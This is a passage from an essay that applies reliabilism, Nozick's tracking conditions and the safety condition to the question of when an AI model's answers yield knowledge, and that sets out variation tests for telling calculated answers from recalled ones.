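Conee and Feldman say that a solution must give a general rule for choosing the relevant type, because anyone who knows which verdict they want can pick a suitable type case by case. The rule's verdicts must also be believable, and the rule can't rely on another theory of justification, for example by making "believing on good evidence" the relevant type.

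Conee and Feldman reject several proposals by these standards. One proposal assigns two runs of a process to the same type only if they share every feature that helped to cause the belief. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets his "magic number" for elms and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like that, his process is perfectly reliable under this proposal, although his reasoning is superstition. The problem is even worse in mathematics. A process whose only possible output is "72 − 45 = 27" is always right, because that statement cannot be false, so even a wild guess would count as reliable.

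Another proposal is that the context of the conversation determines the type of process. But someone who says a friend knows there is a maple tree outside usually has no particular process in mind, and anyone who does may have the wrong one. A bystander might think a birdwatcher identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she actually recognised its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

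Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, is more hopeful. He points out that reliabilism isn't the only theory of justification that lacks a practical method for classifying every case. He also proposes an experiment in which one group would watch films of people forming beliefs and say whether each belief was justified, and a second group would say whether it was formed reliably. If the groups largely agreed, ordinary people would evidently be choosing process types in much the same way, even without a rule.

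That would be good evidence that reliabilism matches how people use the word "justified". It would help less with chatbots, because most people would probably describe the pupil's process as "asking the AI", which covers questions about arithmetic as well as questions about the lives of minor poets.

### Beebe's rule and its collapse

The philosopher James Beebe proposed a more exact rule in 2004, which Dutant and Olsson examine in detail. He first requires that all runs of the same type solve the same kind of problem, use the same algorithm, and take place in systems with the same basic architecture. If one model solves word problems by multiplying and subtracting, while another recalls stored solutions, they use different algorithms, so their runs belong to different types.

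Beebe's rule fits poorly with Durán's claim that we needn't look inside the system. Someone who can't tell which algorithm produced an answer can still measure how often the system is right, but under that rule they may not know whether the measurement covers one process or several.

Many types pass Beebe's test, including "doing this sum by this algorithm on a Wednesday". To remove irrelevant details he uses statistics. A feature F matters to a type T if it changes the probability of a true answer, that is, if

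P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T).

Under the rule, we ignore the day of the week because it presumably doesn't affect reliability. The size of the numbers may well affect reliability, so we divide the type into large-number and small-number problems, then look for further features that matter. A type that no such feature can divide is *homogeneous*. Beebe says the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one that contains the run.

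Dutant and Olsson pose a dilemma for Beebe's rule. If the rule doesn't pick out a determinate process type, which Goldman had already worried might sometimes happen, it leaves reliability undefined. If it does, they argue, a process counts as reliable exactly when the belief it produced is true.

The philosopher Jack Lyons shows how the collapse happens with the example of a program that adds whenever it should multiply. Among positive whole numbers, it is right only about 2 × 2, because 2 + 2 is also 4. "Both numbers are 2" is therefore a feature that matters a great deal. Once the rule separates that case from the rest, the program is 100% reliable on 2 × 2 and 0% reliable on everything else. Any type that contains both true and false answers will split in a similar way, because some feature will separate them, so every true answer will come from a perfectly reliable process and every false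 one from a perfectly unreliable one.

Dutant and Olsson also find serious problems with repairs that allow only some features, such as those that belong to natural scientific kinds. Still, the collapse depends on using every feature that separates right answers from wrong ones, however contrived. An assessor who chooses the features before seeing the results can't separate the answers in that way, although this doesn't show which features are the right ones.

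### Reliable on one topic but not overall

Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time about arithmetic and 60% of the time about minor poets, and the pupil believes whatever it tells her. If nine in ten of her questions are about arithmetic, about 95% of the beliefs she gets from it are true. If nine in ten are about poets, about 64% are. It would be strange if her belief that 27 rolls are left became less justified because she had started asking more questions about poets.

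One solution is to say that she uses two processes, asking about arithmetic and asking about poets. But if she treats every answer alike, nothing in her own thinking distinguishes them. Another solution, which Grote and colleagues mention in their survey, is to keep the single process and measure its reliability only over cases similar to the actual one. Both solutions use the 99% figure for the bakery problem. With either, it is hard to decide how large the group of similar cases must be. A group containing only 2 × 2 is too small, and nobody should choose the group by looking for the answers that turned out right.

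An AI system's reliability can vary with the people it is used on. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, while the worst of them was wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, but says that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors advised. Treatment standards differ between countries, so low agreement with local doctors doesn't necessarily mean Watson was wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reliability figure from one country holds in another.

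### The software around the model

Choosing the process also means choosing between the model and the system built around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments in which a system has to find out the rules by acting. A model can't play without a *harness*, the software that passes it information, keeps track of what has happened and carries out its moves. Suppose a model scores 60% with the organisers' standard harness and, on the same day, 95% with another harness that uses the developer's own features for managing the information the model sees.

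Both scores can be correct because they measure different processes, and the 35-point difference doesn't mean the model improved in a day. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison with other companies' models because it treats them all alike. The higher score is a better guide for someone whose product includes the developer's features. Neither score shows how reliable the model is "by itself", because both were measured with a harness.

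A proof checker can change a process even more. For example, a company might publish several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by a model, only some of which come with proofs in Lean, a computer language precise enough for a program to check every step.

A model that writes proofs may be much less reliable on its own than when its proofs must pass the Lean proof checker. Suppose only 100 of every 1,000 proofs it writes are sound, so it is right 10% of the time on its own. If Lean passes those 100 and one of the 900 unsound proofs, about 99% of the proofs that pass are sound. As with the product that tested its own programs, the combined system may know something that the model alone doesn't.

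The checker confirms that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. It also doesn't make unchecked manuscripts any more reliable, so a single percentage for the whole collection would mix two processes that readers have good reason to judge separately.

### Describing the process before the test

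Philosophers haven't solved the generality problem, but a workable rule for assessors is to write down the process before running the test, using only features that someone could know before learning whether an answer is right. The description should name the model, tools, settings, harness and kind of question, as well as any person involved and the rules they follow. The assessor should define the process as broadly as possible, but divide it wherever there is already good reason to expect a large difference in accuracy.

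For the bakery problem, the description might be "this version of the model, with written working and no calculator, answering two-step word problems in English with whole numbers below 100". The assessor then draws fresh questions of that kind and reports the score with its interval. Anyone who later narrows the description, for example because the system did badly on division, has to test the narrower description on new questions.

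The rule prevents people from choosing a flattering description of the process after seeing the results, but they could still choose one beforehand, and two honest assessors could choose different descriptions. Conee and Feldman could fairly object that the rule identifies the process somebody measured without showing that this process is what makes the belief justified. The rule also depends on what the assessor already has reason to expect, whereas reliabilists usually think justification depends on facts about the process, whether or not anyone knows them.

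Narrow descriptions also leave fewer questions for measuring the reliability of each process. If an assessor divides 2,000 questions into 40 equal groups, each group has only 50, and a score of 48 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 99%.

The most serious weakness is that even a careful description of the task and the system can cover more than one algorithm. The model might calculate the answers to most two-step problems but recall the answers to those that appeared in its training data. If it does both well, it could score 99% without anyone noticing that it uses two methods. Either method could have produced the 27 on the pupil's screen.

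## Asking whether the answer follows the truth: Nozick's conditions and safety

An assessor who knows that a system is right 99% of the time still doesn't know whether its answer to the bakery problem depended on the numbers in the question. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that knowledge requires this sort of dependence, which he called tracking the truth. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

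### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged reprint from the book, gives these conditions for a person S to know a claim p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Philosophers call condition 3 *sensitivity* and condition 4 *adherence*. Nozick used "sensitive" for both halves of tracking, but as Adams, Barker and Clarke point out in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017), the word now usually means condition 3 alone.

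Sensitivity explains why the man looking at the stopped clock doesn't know the time. If it had not been half past four, he would still have read half past four off the dial. It also explains why Smith lacks knowledge in the case of the ten coins. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, the man who got the job would not have had ten, but Smith, thinking of Jones, would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten.

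Adherence covers nearby situations as well as the actual one, so it adds to the requirements that p is true and that S believes it. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to give him beliefs. They happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. He meets the sensitivity condition, since he would not believe this if nobody had put him there. But the psychologists could just as easily have made him believe that he was at the seaside, so he fails adherence and doesn't know that he is in the tank.

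Nozick also discusses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which a country's newspapers correctly report that someone has killed the dictator, then all print false denials. One person misses the denials and still believes the original report. Nozick holds that he doesn't know it's true, because he would have stopped believing it, like everyone else, if he had seen the denials. A chatbot could be in the same position if its web search happened to return the one accurate page about an event and missed fifty later pages that wrongly deny it.

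### Holding the method fixed

These four conditions give the wrong result when someone would have formed the same belief in a different way if it were false. A grandmother sees her grandson walking about and believes that he is well. If he were ill, her relatives would tell her he was fine to spare her worry, and she would still believe he was well. Her belief fails the sensitivity condition, although she plainly knows that he is well because she can see him.

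Nozick's solution was to keep the method the same in the imagined situation. Clarke, Adams and Barker, in *Methods Matter* (2017), set out his revised conditions, which come to this, with M as the method:

- Sensitivity: if p were false and S used M to find out whether p, S would not come to believe p by M.
- Adherence: if p were true and S used M to find out whether p, S would come to believe p by M.

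The grandmother's method was to look at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that something was wrong, so it doesn't matter what her relatives would have told her. Similarly, a shop's chatbot might read the number of chairs in stock from a live database, and use last month's figure when the database is down. This fallback doesn't undermine today's answer if that answer came from the database.

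Some beliefs rest on two methods at once. In Nozick's example, a father believes that his son is innocent of a crime, partly because the trial proved it and partly out of faith in his son. Following the evidence tracks the truth here, but faith doesn't. Under Nozick's rule, the father knows that his son is innocent if one of his methods meets the conditions and no method that fails them outweighs it. The method that outweighs the other is the one he would follow if they disagreed. If he would still have believed in his son's innocence after the court had proved his son guilty, his faith outweighs the evidence, and he doesn't know that his son is innocent, even though he followed a sound proof of it.

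The rule suggests a way to test a model that both calculates the answer 27 and recalls it from a familiar problem. An assessor can change the 45 rolls to 50, so that calculation gives 22 but recall still gives 27. If the model answers 27, it follows recall when the two methods conflict. By Nozick's rule, it then didn't know the original answer either, even if it had calculated it correctly.

All this assumes that we can tell when two situations involve the same method. Nozick counted methods as the same if they would seem the same "from the inside", to the person using them. By this test, someone reading a newspaper and someone in a tank having an identical experience use the same method.

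This test is hard to apply to a language model, which may have no experiences. The nearest equivalent might be the text it receives. A genuine web page and a perfect forgery would then be alike for the model, just as the newspaper and the tank are alike for a person. But calculating an answer and recalling it would also count as the same method if both runs began with the same question. We could instead require the same internal computation, but "inside" would then refer to something only engineers can examine, which is hardly what Nozick meant.

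A description of the method can also be too broad or too narrow for Nozick's purposes, which is a version of the generality problem, as Barrington shows in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*. Suppose the grandmother's method is "looking at her grandson". If he were ill, he might sit quietly with a book, and she might think he was well. If her method is instead "watching him run around at full speed", keeping the method fixed means that he runs around at full speed even when he is ill, so she can't notice the illness. Barrington concludes that if we describe methods this narrowly, no belief is sensitive, because the evidence can't change.

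Describing a model's method as "answering this exact prompt" has the same defect. A better description holds the model, tools and settings fixed and lets the content of the question vary.

### Truths that could not have been false

Sums cause a different problem because a true sum, such as 72 − 45 = 27, is a *necessary truth*, one that could not have been false. On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is automatically true, because there is no possible world in which the "if" part holds and the rest fails. So anyone who believes a true sum meets the sensitivity condition, even a pupil who picked 27 by rolling dice.

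Nozick accepted that, for necessary truths, adherence has to separate knowledge from lucky belief. It excludes the pupil with the dice, because they could easily have fallen differently and she would have written something else. But it doesn't exclude a pupil who has decided to write 27 under every subtraction problem, because she would still get this one right if circumstances were slightly different. Adams and colleagues say that Nozick struggled with conditionals that have impossible antecedents, and they propose using relevance logic, in which an impossible statement doesn't imply every other statement. That may make sensitivity a real condition again, but an assessor still can't test what a pupil would write if 72 − 45 were 28.

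The usual solution is to consider similar questions. Several philosophers, including Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, have suggested that a method gives knowledge only if it wouldn't easily lead to false beliefs about them. The pupil who always writes 27 would be wrong about 72 − 50, so she doesn't know that 72 − 45 is 27. This justifies testing a model with changed numbers. The assessor can check whether the model's method gives right answers to similar sums without having to suppose that arithmetic could have been different.

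If the bakery is real, the claim that 27 rolls are left can be tested as it stands, because the baker might have sold 50 rolls instead of 45. The changed question then describes something that could have happened. The same test works for both the claim about the rolls and the claim about the sum.

A case that John Williams and Neil Sinhababu published in 2015 shows that the new answer must be right, not merely different. A clock jumps to five o'clock at four and then runs backwards for an hour. You wake from a nap at exactly half past four, see that the clock shows half past four, and believe it. If it had been 4.31, the clock would have shown 4.29, and you would have believed that instead. Williams and Sinhababu conclude that your belief meets Nozick's conditions even though you don't know the time.

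Clarke and colleagues reply that Nozick meant the method to be reliable for a range of nearby beliefs, and this clock is wrong at all other minutes of the hour. They also argue that the clockmaker might have built the clock to show half past four at some other time. They may be amending Nozick more than interpreting him, because condition 3 requires only that S not believe p. The amendment is still a good one, because it excludes mistakes that a model could easily make.

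Suppose a model swaps the digits of the last number in a problem. If the baker sells 44 rolls, the swap makes no difference and the model correctly answers 28. If the assessor changes 44 to 45, the model uses 54 instead and answers 18. It no longer gives its old answer, as condition 3 requires, but the right answer is 27.

Nobody has a precise rule for which questions count as neighbours. A child who can subtract two-digit numbers knows that 72 − 45 is 27 even if she can't do long division, so the neighbours of that question presumably don't include every arithmetic question.

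### Tracking as a pair of probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush replaced Nozick's counterfactuals with conditional probabilities in *Tracking Truth* (2005). Besides being true, a belief must meet two conditions of this form:

P(S does not believe p | p is false) > t

P(S believes p | p is true) > t

The vertical bar means "given that", and t is a high threshold, such as 0.95. Roush's version allows a few exceptions, whereas Nozick's "would" allows none in the nearest situations. Roush's version also suits testing, because an assessor can estimate the probabilities from test results.

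The useful pneumonia program found 18 of the 20 ill people and cleared 931 of the 980 healthy ones. If p is "this patient has pneumonia" and we treat the program's output as its belief, its adherence is 18/20, or 0.90, and its sensitivity in Nozick's sense is 931/980, or 0.95.

Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" differently from Nozick. They call 0.90 the test's *sensitivity* and 0.95 its *specificity*. When p is the claim that the patient is ill, medical sensitivity corresponds to Nozick's adherence, and medical specificity corresponds to Nozick's sensitivity. If p is the claim that the patient is healthy, the numbers swap, and the program's sensitivity in Nozick's sense is 0.90.

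The program that prints "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time, but it fails Nozick's tracking test. For the claim "this patient is healthy", its adherence is perfect, but its sensitivity in Nozick's sense is zero, because it prints "healthy" for ill people too. On the tracking account, a healthy patient who relies on it therefore doesn't know that she is healthy, a conclusion that was hard to reach with simple reliabilism.

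Using only these two probabilities causes trouble with claims that are rarely true. If the threshold were 0.85, the useful program would pass, and the 18 ill people it found could count as knowing that they are ill, although only 27% of its "ill" answers are true. A higher threshold would help with this disease but not with a much rarer one, so the separate results for each answer still matter. True sums also remain a problem, because the probability that a true sum is false is zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

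### Barns and the failure of closure

In a case Alvin Goldman discussed in 1976, Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. He doesn't know that the area is full of papier-mâché barns that look just like real ones from the road. Nozick concludes that Henry doesn't know the object is a barn, although his eyesight is good and most people's first thought is that he has simply seen one. If the object had not been a barn, it might well have been a fake, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn. If all the fakes were in another country, he could know.

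Some philosophers reject this verdict because it seems odd that papier-mâché barns Henry has never looked at should stop him from knowing. Ernest Sosa, for example, holds that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge. On that view, the sensitivity condition is too strict even in a case that its defenders count as a success.

Saul Kripke used the barns against Nozick. Suppose the barn Henry sees is red and nobody can make the fakes red. Henry's belief that he is looking at a red barn is sensitive, because if it were false, he might be looking at a white barn or a white fake, and he would not believe that it was a red barn. His belief that it is a barn isn't sensitive, because a white fake might have stood there instead, and he would have taken it for a barn. On Nozick's account, Henry would then know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

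Nozick had already accepted results like this. Philosophers call knowledge *closed* if people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know. Nozick rejected closure, using himself as an example. He knew that he was awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. If he hadn't been, he might have been standing up or in a nearby town, and he would not have believed that he was on the chair. His sitting in Jerusalem implies that he was not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while psychologists gave him the experience of being in Jerusalem. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he wasn't. So he didn't know that he wasn't in the tank, even though he could deduce it from something he knew.

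Nozick thought the failure of closure was an advantage of his theory, because it explains why a sceptic can seem right about the tank although we still know ordinary things. Many philosophers take it as a reason to reject the theory. Kripke's case makes the failure harder to accept, because it requires only ordinary materials such as paint and papier-mâché, not a far-fetched scenario like the tank.

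Adams and colleagues think that a defender of sensitivity can keep closure. They apply the sensitivity condition to the person's reason for the belief. For example, Jimmy sees a zebra at the zoo and works out that it isn't a wildebeest, although he has no idea what a wildebeest looks like. His reason is that the animal is a zebra, which would be false if it were a wildebeest. By the same approach, Henry knows that he is looking at a barn if his reason is that it looks like a red barn, because only a real barn there would look like that. If he goes by its shape alone, he doesn't know that it is a barn, and noticing its colour afterwards doesn't help.

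If we keep closure, we must accept that Jimmy can also know by deduction that the animal isn't a cross between a zebra and a donkey, even if he couldn't tell such a cross from a zebra. Adams and colleagues say that he lacks *contrastive knowledge*, the knowledge that the animal is a zebra rather than a cross. His mother, a zoologist who would see the difference, can have it.

Assessors are safer testing an implied claim separately. A program may track whether patients have pneumonia without being able to tell real X-rays from forged ones, and a test that varies only the condition of the patients' lungs provides no evidence about whether the program can detect forgeries.

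### Barrington's counterexamples

Barrington gives thirteen counterexamples to tracking. In some, a belief tracks the truth but doesn't seem to be knowledge. For example, someone dislikes a doctor so much that they believe the opposite of whatever he says. The doctor lies to them that antibiotics treat influenza, and they conclude, correctly, that antibiotics don't. If antibiotics did treat influenza, the doctor would have said that they didn't, and the listener would have believed that they did.

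A defender of tracking could describe the method more broadly, as contradicting people one dislikes, a method that would often lead to false beliefs. But this brings back the problem of how to choose the description. In another case, a patient trusts a medical test that all the published evidence has discredited, but the test happens to be very accurate. Barrington admits that externalists may not see a problem here, because they don't think knowledge depends on the evidence a person has.

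The most relevant case for models involves a tourist in Australia who thinks that sharks have hooked fins and dolphins have straight ones. It is naturally the other way round, but the government has secretly reshaped the fins of both animals. The tourist therefore identifies sharks correctly, and would do so next time too, because the reshaping cancels out the mistake.

The model that got 74 for 6 × 12 and miscopied 45 as 47 also made errors that cancelled. If it made them by chance, changing the numbers would probably reveal them. But a model that always added two to both figures would answer every such problem correctly, so testing its answers could never reveal the errors. Barrington would presumably say that this model lacks knowledge, because it reaches the answer through falsehoods. A defender of tracking could reply that (6 × 12 + 2) − (45 + 2) is a roundabout but sound way to calculate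 the answer. The model reasons from a falsehood only if it believes that 6 × 12 is 74, and it could use 74 in the calculation without believing that.

An irrelevant cue can also track the truth. If a test's author always put the right answer third, a model that always picked the third option would get every question in that author's tests right. It would still be right if the number of rolls sold changed, because the third option would change too. Changing the numbers would not reveal this shortcut unless the assessor also moved the options around.

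Barrington also describes beliefs that seem to be knowledge but don't track the truth. An officer authorises a nuclear strike that destroys a country, and correctly concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, there was one absurd way to survive, which involved tin foil, a headstand and a mouthful of tomato juice. The nearest situation in which Frank is alive is one in which he was doing the headstand, because a situation in which nobody dropped the bomb would change the fate of a whole country. The officer would still have thought Frank dead, so his belief isn't sensitive, but it seems perverse to say that he doesn't know.

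### Safety

Safety gives a more plausible result. The officer's belief could not easily have been false, because Frank was unlikely to be standing on his head in tin foil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Williamson, Pritchard and Sosa as the condition's main defenders.

Sosa's 1999 version of safety is that a person would believe p only if p were true. Pritchard's 2005 version, which *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes, is that the belief is true in nearly all, if not all, nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Williamson doesn't offer safety as part of a definition of knowledge, because he thinks we judge which cases are similar enough partly by our grasp of what knowledge is.

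Sosa's condition looks like Nozick's turned round:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe p.
- Safety: if S believed p, p would be true.

Sensitivity and safety would be equivalent if they were ordinary "if" statements, but they are counterfactuals. Sensitivity can depend on a remote situation, as it does for George's belief that no demon is deceiving him, while safety depends only on nearby situations.

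Sosa illustrates the difference with a bag of rubbish. A man drops it down the chute in his block of flats and believes it will soon be in the basement. If it weren't going to get there, it would probably have snagged on the way down, and he would still believe it was about to arrive, so his belief isn't sensitive. But if bags in this chute hardly ever snag, his belief is safe, and most people would say he knows.

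In lottery cases, sensitivity seems to give the better verdict. Sophia believes that she will lose a fair lottery because her chance of losing is 99.99%, and she does lose. Adams and colleagues say that her belief was safe but wasn't knowledge, since she would have believed the same with a winning ticket. Pritchard would deny that the belief was safe. He counts a win as a nearby possibility, though a very improbable one, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. So the verdict on safety can depend on whether "nearby" means probable or similar to what actually happened.

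### Can a reliable model give its users knowledge?

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model can be very reliable and still not put its users in a position to know that its answers are correct. His main example is a Covid detector that relies partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders in a chest X-ray.

Vandenburgh compares a true answer from such a model with a belief based on a stopped clock. He notes, however, that the man who looks at the clock uses a good method in unlucky surroundings, whereas the model's method itself depends on luck. He therefore suggests that a closer comparison may be the Blue Bus case, which philosophers of law use to discuss purely statistical evidence. In that case, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city.

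Someone who concludes that a Blue Bus caused the crash will be right in most such cases. But it would be wrong to punish the company on this basis alone, and we would want to keep looking for witnesses. The 80% figure has no direct connection with this crash. Another company's bus could easily have caused it, and the figure would have been the same, so the belief isn't safe.

For Vandenburgh, trusting a model means treating its output as enough to settle what to believe. He also holds that we may stop inquiring, and act on a belief, only if we know it is true. So if a model's output supports a belief only in the way the 80% figure does, we shouldn't trust the model, however often it is right.

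A computational reliabilist can reply that a wrong feature matters only if it makes the model less accurate in use. This view, which Vandenburgh attributes to a 2021 paper by Mishra, has considerable merit. If another hospital positions its patients differently, a model that relies on the space above their shoulders will probably make more mistakes, and a reliabilist who measures its accuracy there will find them.

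Vandenburgh himself describes an irrelevant feature that does no harm. A model has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, an irrelevant number that is 0 or 1 too. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0, so the model is always right. Someone who examined its workings would find that y affects the calculation, but y never makes an answer wrong.

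The disagreement is therefore about features that could cause a model to make errors but rarely do. Vandenburgh's example is a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. It could be right nearly all the time, but he calls its correct identification of a gull unsafe because it would also classify a warbler in front of the same water as a gull.

This verdict doesn't fit easily with how Vandenburgh treats another case, in which a Covid detector mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. He says that the detector's diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare but become unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients. He suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough. By that standard, if warblers almost never appear in front of water, the gull identification is safe, and a reliabilist would have little to disagree with. To defend the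 stricter verdict, Vandenburgh would have to count a warbler in front of water as nearby because it is similar to the actual case, even though it is improbable, or appeal to sensitivity.

His claim about action is also doubtful. Doctors regularly act on probabilities, and may be right to prescribe antibiotics for an infection that is only 90% likely. Our reluctance to blame the Blue Bus company may have as much to do with fairness in court as with knowledge. Still, a patient who wants to know about her own lungs has good reason to ask whether the output would have been the same if her lungs had been different.

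### From the conditions to tests

An assessor can't observe other possible worlds, so they have to change the inputs instead. This works well for the bakery problem. The prompt contains everything that determines the answer, so changing 45 to 50 in the text is as good as changing what the baker did.

Editing the prompt works less well for testing facts that aren't in it, because changing a question about Austria doesn't change the facts about Austria. An assessor might write, "Suppose Austria's capital were Graz. What would its capital be?" Answering "Graz" shows that a model can follow a supposition, but not that it would have stopped believing Vienna was the capital if that had been false.

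If Graz had been Austria's capital for a century, this would have appeared in books and on websites, and a model trained on them would probably have learned "Graz". A recalled answer can therefore be sensitive to the truth through the training text. But if Austria had moved its capital last month, a model trained a year ago and working without a web search would still answer "Vienna". Assessors can get some evidence about this sensitivity by asking about facts that changed before and after the training data ends, such as who holds a public office.

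Vandenburgh points out that moving a patient a few centimetres alters many pixels in an X-ray, although the situation has barely changed. Very different situations can also produce identical inputs, as when a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of an ill patient's. So a program that a doctored image can fool may still give safe answers in a hospital where nobody is likely to doctor the images.

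| Condition | Test that bears on it | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Compare it with a checked answer key | The key may contain mistakes |
| Sensitivity | Variation test: change the question so that its correct answer changes | Editing a prompt does not change the world, so the test works best when the prompt contains all the relevant facts |
| No false answers to neighbouring questions, for necessary truths | Variation test with changed numbers, where the new answer must be right | No precise rule determines which questions are neighbours |
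| Adherence | Adherence test: reword or repeat the question | A model that always gives one fixed answer passes |
| Safety | Robustness test: try other conditions that could easily arise in use | The assessor has to judge which conditions are close enough to matter |

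## Variation tests: changing the question so that the right answer changes

A model that picks 27 for the bakery problem may have calculated it, recalled it or favoured the third option. An assessor can often tell these apart by changing the number of rolls sold and checking whether the model gives the new correct answer. When a problem contains all the relevant facts, this comes close to testing sensitivity in Nozick's sense.

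### Building a changed question

The assessor first chooses a detail that the answer depends on, such as the number of trays or the number of rolls sold. The baker's name is unsuitable because changing it leaves the answer at 27. The assessor then changes the chosen detail and works out the new answer, preferably by two different methods, since a mistake in the answer key would cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

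The new number has to make sense and leave the problem about as hard as before. Suppose the original problem has a baker sell 45 of his 72 rolls. Changing 45 to 80 doesn't work, because he can't sell more rolls than he has. Changing it to 50 makes the problem a little easier, because 72 − 50 needs no borrowing from the tens. Changing it to 48 keeps the borrowing and changes the answer from 27 to 24.

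In a multiple-choice test, the options need to change too. The original options were 33, 63, 27 and 117, and 27 was correct. For the version with 48 rolls, the assessor could offer 120, 27, 66 and 24. A model that calculates will pick 24, one that recalls the old answer will pick 27, and one that favours the third option will pick 66. A single answer is weak evidence because the model may have made a mistake or guessed, but its choices over many problems should show which method it uses most often.

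### Scoring pairs and counting old answers

Questions differ a lot in difficulty, so the assessor should compare each original with its own variant as well as comparing the total scores. Suppose a model gets 190 of 200 originals right and 180 of the 200 variants. What matters is how many pairs it split. Let b be the number of pairs in which it got only the original right, and c the number in which it got only the variant right. *McNemar's test*, a standard method for paired results, calculates

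(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the changes made no difference to the model, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With b = 12 and c = 2 it is 7.1, so chance is a poor explanation of the drop. The figure is only 3.3 when b = 20 and c = 10, although the totals are still 190 and 180, because the model gained on so many variants that its net loss could fairly easily be due to chance.

Even a clear drop doesn't show that the model was recalling answers, so the assessor also needs to count how many of the wrong answers to the variants match the old answer. If the model keeps answering 27 when the baker has sold 48 rolls, recall is the likely explanation. If it answers 34, it has probably made an ordinary subtraction error, borrowing from the tens without taking one off.

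Counting how often a model's wrong answers repeat the old answer works best when the model has to write its own answer. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer to the variant is the old answer, so the count adds nothing. With four options, a model that picks at random among the wrong ones will pick the old answer a third of the time. A model can also repeat the old answer because it misread the new number, so a repeat is evidence of recall but doesn't prove it.

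### Familiar documents and invented ones

Someone who answers questions about an article on the Apollo programme may be using the article or what she already knew. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for language models. They prepared 12 questions on the opening section of each of 100 Wikipedia articles about famous subjects. They then made ten versions of each section by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, which gave 12,000 changed questions.

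Careless replacements would have made the articles incoherent. For example, if 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers had to add up in the same way. Events also had to stay in the same order. An AI model drafted the questions and the replacement rules. People then checked its work and had to intervene in almost half of the questions and answers.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, telling them to use only the article. A third of the questions have answers that change with the article, such as the number of years between two events. Another third have answers that stay the same, and the article doesn't contain the answers to the rest.

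All nine models did worse with the invented articles on questions that needed some reasoning and whose answers changed, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Where the answers stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a clear loss. The paper's headline figure of 15.7 points comes from one small model on one type of question.

We would expect that difference if the models sometimes relied on memory, because a remembered answer would still be right for questions whose answer hadn't changed. But the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough.

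The wrong answers give little support to the idea that the models were mostly recalling the original answers. On the reasoning questions with changed answers, Tighidet and colleagues report that models repeated the original answer at rates of only 1.0% to 3.2%. But these rates are probably too low. According to an appendix, they are averages of per-question rates, and any question a model never got wrong counts as zero, so an accurate model's average includes many zeros.

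Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, gave 325 wrong answers to 3,000 changed questions of this kind. Its reported repeat rate was 2.0%, averaged over 300 questions with ten versions each, so there could have been up to about 60 repeats. That would be nearly a fifth of its errors, and at least four in five must have been something else.

Invented names might also have lowered the count because they gave the models no familiar cue for recall. Tighidet and colleagues checked this by keeping the famous names and changing only the numbers and dates. The reported rates for the four models they tested were still only about 2% to 3%.

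So familiarity helps these models, but mostly not by supplying the final answer. Nobody has shown how it does help. Perhaps invented names are harder to keep apart. If so, some of the drop reflects ordinary difficulty and is weak evidence about whether the model knew the original answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate nearly doubled with the invented articles, but its answers still usually followed the article. Across all question types, it was right 95.7% of the time with the real articles and 92.3% with the invented ones, which were about people and places that don't exist.

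### One changed number, with and without working

A model that answers a maths problem at once, without writing any working, may be recalling the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined such cases in 11 languages, using school maths problems and three models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they kept only the problems it could solve without working, then changed one number in each problem.

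In English, the models gave the old answer on 27–32% of the changed problems when they wrote no working, and on 16–25% when they did. In Swahili, which the models had presumably seen much less of, the figures were 37–52% without working and 19–22% with it.

These figures measure something different from the ones in *MemoReason*, which look far better. Liu and colleagues gave each model ten tries and counted a match if the old answer appeared in any of them. A model that gives the old answer on 4% of tries has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.96^10) of giving it at least once in ten. Around 10% of the edits also left the right answer unchanged by mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on memorisation.

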